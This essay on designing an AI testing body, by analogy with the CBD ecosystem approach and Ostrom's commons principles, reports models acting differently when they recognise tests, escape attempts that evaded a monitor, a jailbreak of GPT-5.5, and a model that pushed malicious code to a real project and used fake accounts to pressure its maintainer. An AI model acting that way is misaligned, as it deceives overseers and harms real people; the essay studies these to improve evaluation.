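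Anthropic has looked for the same effect in its models' internal workings. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, these indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic and UK AISI studied the same models but disagree on whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

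Feedback from evaluations becomes lopsided, because a failure can still reveal a lot while a pass may reveal very little. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the real people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore advises evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

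Monitors that watch models at work face a related problem. UK AISI had models try to escape simulated environments while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the environment with the weakest protection, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. These figures leave out refusals, which made up 64 percent of Mythos 5.2's runs. As 凤凰网科技 reports, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and UK AISI still considers monitoring useful.

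Because of these problems, a testing body can't simply monitor scores on secret scenarios and relax its oversight when they are good, as in the simplest version of the framework. A better version would also check scores against records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do, and against evidence from inside the model. Developers hold both, so the testing body would need deep access to learn anything reliable about behaviour. Capability tests are less affected, because a model can't fake a skill it lacks, although it could hide one it has.

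### Models change within months

The analogy fails on timescale. Managers on the Fraser River waited four years to see what happened to one generation of sockeye salmon. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers research on more than 30 frontier systems in two years. At that pace, the institute would study more than 60 systems in four years.

Findings can go out of date before anyone publishes them. In April 2026, UK AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works across many kinds of request. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, so its finding applied to earlier safeguards than the ones released to the public.

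General conclusions about models also go out of date quickly. Four days before the experiment on Fable 5.2, peralice published a post arguing that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously in a test. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) followed up a warning from May about how oversight might erode. By December, many of the properties it tracked were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

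The CBD's principles allow faster decisions than their emphasis on the long term suggests. The parties wanted the scale of management to fit the problem, and according to the CBD's guidance, "long-term, inflexible decisions are likely to be inadequate or even destructive". Speed also helps evaluators learn, because they can run the same experiment on a dozen models in a year, while a salmon manager might see ten results in a career.

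More results don't always mean more knowledge, however, because evaluators may learn little about a new model from studying its predecessor. Sockeye remain the same species from one generation to the next, but a new model may be trained on different data, by a different method, and have abilities the previous one lacked.

Evaluators can learn more lasting things about their own methods. If comparing used and fresh items shows that a test set wears out after 10 runs instead of 20, they can use that to plan the next set, whichever models are on the market. They could also learn which kinds of scenario models recognise most easily, though they would have to keep checking. Adaptive management therefore suits maintaining tests better than controlling any particular model.

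The speed of AI development requires changes to the design but doesn't make it unworkable. Long-term aims can stay, such as keeping enough skilled evaluators and being able to detect serious failures, but findings about particular models need short expiry dates. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) gives another reason to test early: risks now emerge during development itself. A meeting every two years, like the COP's, could review the aims but would be too infrequent to supervise the tests.

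### Some errors may not be survivable

A manager who learns by doing must be able to survive the mistakes. In the pond example, the trial was worthwhile only if the damage from a collapse stayed below a limit.

UK AISI also made a survivable mistake in July 2026. During a cybersecurity exercise with the internet available, it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI (2026) reported that this caused no real-world harm.

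The institute then followed adaptive management by pausing its riskiest cyber tests, tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it could resume most of its work by 1 October. But UK AISI had not set the limit on how much it could lose, because that depended partly on how a stranger responded to fake accounts.

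Errors also have to be found in time. One of the incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) happened in January, but the company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. A seven-month delay is tolerable for a small intrusion, but not for an attack that is still spreading.

Some errors can't be undone. If a developer publishes a model's weights and evaluators later discover that the model can help make a weapon, the developer can delete its own copy, but nobody can recall the copies others have downloaded. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, which makes sense because a company can respond to the reversible kind after it happens.

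Trial and error can't even establish that a disaster is rare enough to risk. Suppose each trial yields lessons worth $1 million, and a disaster would cost $10 billion. A trial is then worthwhile only if its chance of disaster is below 1 in 10,000. After n trials without a failure, a statistical rule of thumb gives 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Evaluators would therefore need about 30,000 trials without a disaster to be that confident the chance is below 1 in 10,000. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, they should expect about 30 disasters in that many trials.

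Conservationists also face irreversible losses, such as extinction. The parties allowed for this under Principle 9 by urging caution about any decision that "may foreclose options". Evaluators can also experiment on a small scale, by looking for the early steps of an attack in a sealed environment instead of waiting for a complete one.

These precautions make the first problem worse. The safer a test is, the less it resembles real use, and the easier it may be for a model to recognise. Making the test more realistic, for example by allowing internet access, brings back the danger to outsiders. Salmon managers don't face this trade-off, because salmon don't notice that a trial is small.

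Learning by doing fails for the worst harms. Where the possible loss is a deadly epidemic, it is better not to know what happens outside the range already observed, even though Walters complained that cautious managers never find out. A testing body would need to set limits in advance and not test them by crossing them. The method still works well for smaller, reversible failures, such as a model exceeding its instructions in a sealed environment.

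### Some information has to stay secret

Under Principle 11, managers should share all relevant information with everyone who has a stake. Villages that know how many fish remain in their lake can make better decisions, and the count is unlikely to help anyone destroy the lake. In AI testing, the most useful finding may also be the most dangerous to publish. If UK AISI had released its jailbreak for GPT-5.5 before OpenAI fixed the flaw, anyone could have used it.

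*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines the risks of letting outsiders test closed models. The report, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, drew on three workshops and input from 39 experts. It distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets evaluators question a model and see its answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of its internal workings or retrain it on new data, and white-box access gives them everything, including the weights and training data.

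They then rated how much each type of access could help a thief or attacker, or lead to an accident. The table lists the risks they rated high.

| What evaluators receive | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | People find ways around its safeguards |
| A view of its internal workings, including weights | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| The ability to change the model | Tampering, removal of safeguards, use in real attacks, access that outlasts the agreement |
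| Training data | Rivals rebuild the model's abilities, accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |

Evaluation data and results were rated among the least risky to share overall, but an attacker can still learn from them which weaknesses testers have found and which defences are in place. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in emphasising the dangers of access. But at least one of the dangers is real. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network.

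Hurel and colleagues want evaluators' access to match the purpose of each test, so that an evaluator who only needs a model's answers doesn't receive its weights. Evaluators who need the weights could examine them in a secure environment from which they can't export anything, using credentials that expire automatically. Developers and evaluators would agree in advance how quickly to report a dangerous discovery. No international standard for such arrangements existed when Hurel and colleagues wrote, so access decisions remained ad hoc.

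The CBD's parties also left room for confidentiality. They made the sharing in Principle 11 subject to decisions under Article 8(j) of the treaty, which protects the traditional knowledge of indigenous and local communities and calls for their approval before others use it more widely. Conservationists keep some information secret for practical reasons too, such as the nest sites of rare birds, which egg thieves could rob.

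To preserve secrecy, a testing body would therefore limit who sees its live test items and share hazardous findings only with people who can act on them. This would make it harder for the public to check results. Thai villagers could correct the official fishery figures because they knew the river themselves, but a hospital manager who doubts a secret test result has no such knowledge to check it against and must rely on the reviewers.

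### Companies own the models, and people write the tests

The CBD's parties are sovereign states. Their principles are only advice, but governments have the legal power to act on them. A government that accepts that a marsh needs protection can stop a farmer from draining it.

In most countries, the equivalent decision about an AI model belongs to its developer. UK AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards but had no power to delay the release. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that no frontier developer should decide whether its own model is safe to release. UK AISI has not asked for the power to delay releases. In October 2026, it wrote that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers but hoped to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards.

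The analogy fails when five developers adopt principles together, because they take the place of the governments at the COP but more closely resemble farmers who have agreed among themselves how to treat their marshes. People affected by the developers' decisions, like a town downstream of those marshes, have no government to turn to unless one is added to the arrangement. Private ownership alone isn't the problem, since much of the land that the ecosystem approach covers is private. The analogy would fit much better if governments adopted the principles and applied them to developers. Even then, a developer can move some of its operations abroad, which a country can't do with its forests, and the United States, home to most of the leading developers, never joined the CBD.

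Unlike a test set, a fish stock also replenishes itself, so it may recover if boats stay in harbour for a few years. Limiting or even stopping the use of a test set only slows its loss of value, because past exposure can't be undone and models keep improving.

The testing body's sustainable yield therefore depends on its budget, whereas a lake's depends on how fast its fish reproduce. If a test set costs $2 million and lasts for 20 runs, developers that want 60 runs a year need three new sets every year, for $6 million. If the price of difficult items doubles, the same budget supports only 30 runs a year.

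People have long shared resources that they had to build and repair. Ostrom studied irrigation systems whose users had to maintain the canals, and the CBD's parties included "human-made ecosystems" in the scope of Principle 10. A test reserve is more like an irrigation canal than a wild fishery, so rules about who contributes labour matter more than rules about who limits their use. The framework can accommodate this change of emphasis.

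### Tests have no value of their own

The parties to the CBD wanted people to manage ecosystems partly for their intrinsic value, but nobody would want to preserve an AI test for its own sake. If every dangerous model disappeared, people could discard the tests for them without losing anything.

The analogy fails when a testing body's reserve of sealed test sets runs low. A conservationist would protect the last breeding pair of a rare bird, but an evaluator with one set left should use it if a developer has a model that may be able to attack power grids. A test that could reveal the danger has no value if it goes unused.

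Several things could be the counterpart of the ecosystem:

- The test reserve is the part that wears out, but it is a tool, more like the nets than the lake.
- The models are complex and hard to predict, like an ecosystem, but the aim of testing is not to conserve them. Sometimes the right response to a result is to withdraw the model.
- The network of developers, evaluators, customers and regulators does interact as a whole. But it could thrive commercially while producing comforting and useless results.
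- Society's ability to find out in time whether a model is dangerous, and to act on the answer, depends on all of these working together.

The last candidate fits best. The treaty defines an ecosystem as a functional unit, and Principle 5 puts its functioning ahead of any single species. On this reading, test items resemble a species that matters for what it does, and a reliable early warning resembles an ecosystem service. The people and other living things that a dangerous model could harm have intrinsic value, but nothing inside the testing system does.

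The principles also draw on traditions other than conservation. Holling's group applied adaptive management to the spruce budworm, a pest that foresters wanted to control. Testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour is more like managing an outbreak than protecting a marsh. The principles still apply if the council states its aim as finding dangers in time and treats a full reserve of unused test items as a means of doing so.

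### Which failures are particular to the CBD?

A framework based on Ostrom's eight principles would avoid some of these problems, because they include no duty to share all relevant information with every stakeholder and no claim about intrinsic value. Ostrom also worked with resource users rather than governments, so putting developers at the centre would distort the framework less. The conflicts over secrecy, sovereignty and intrinsic value come mainly from the CBD's text, so someone designing a testing body could remove them by rewriting a few principles.

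Evaluation awareness is a problem for any framework that relies on monitoring. Ostrom's monitors expect people to hide what they do, but they can inspect a fishing boat directly. An evaluator who looks at a model's answers may see only how the model behaves when it detects signs of a test. Neither list of principles covers how to manage something that can recognise when it is being measured.

Irreversible harm is also a problem for both frameworks. It limits the CBD's learning by doing and undermines Ostrom's advice to start with light penalties. A few bottles of sake are a sensible punishment for someone who cuts grass too early on the village common. But if a developer's first offence is to let a dangerous model's weights leak, deterring a second may come too late to prevent irreversible harm.

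Speed is also partly a general problem. Many of the commons that Ostrom studied had decades or centuries to adjust their rules, but a testing body may have only months between one generation of models and the next. Although it can borrow those rules, it will have to work out for itself, and quickly, which ones suit AI models.
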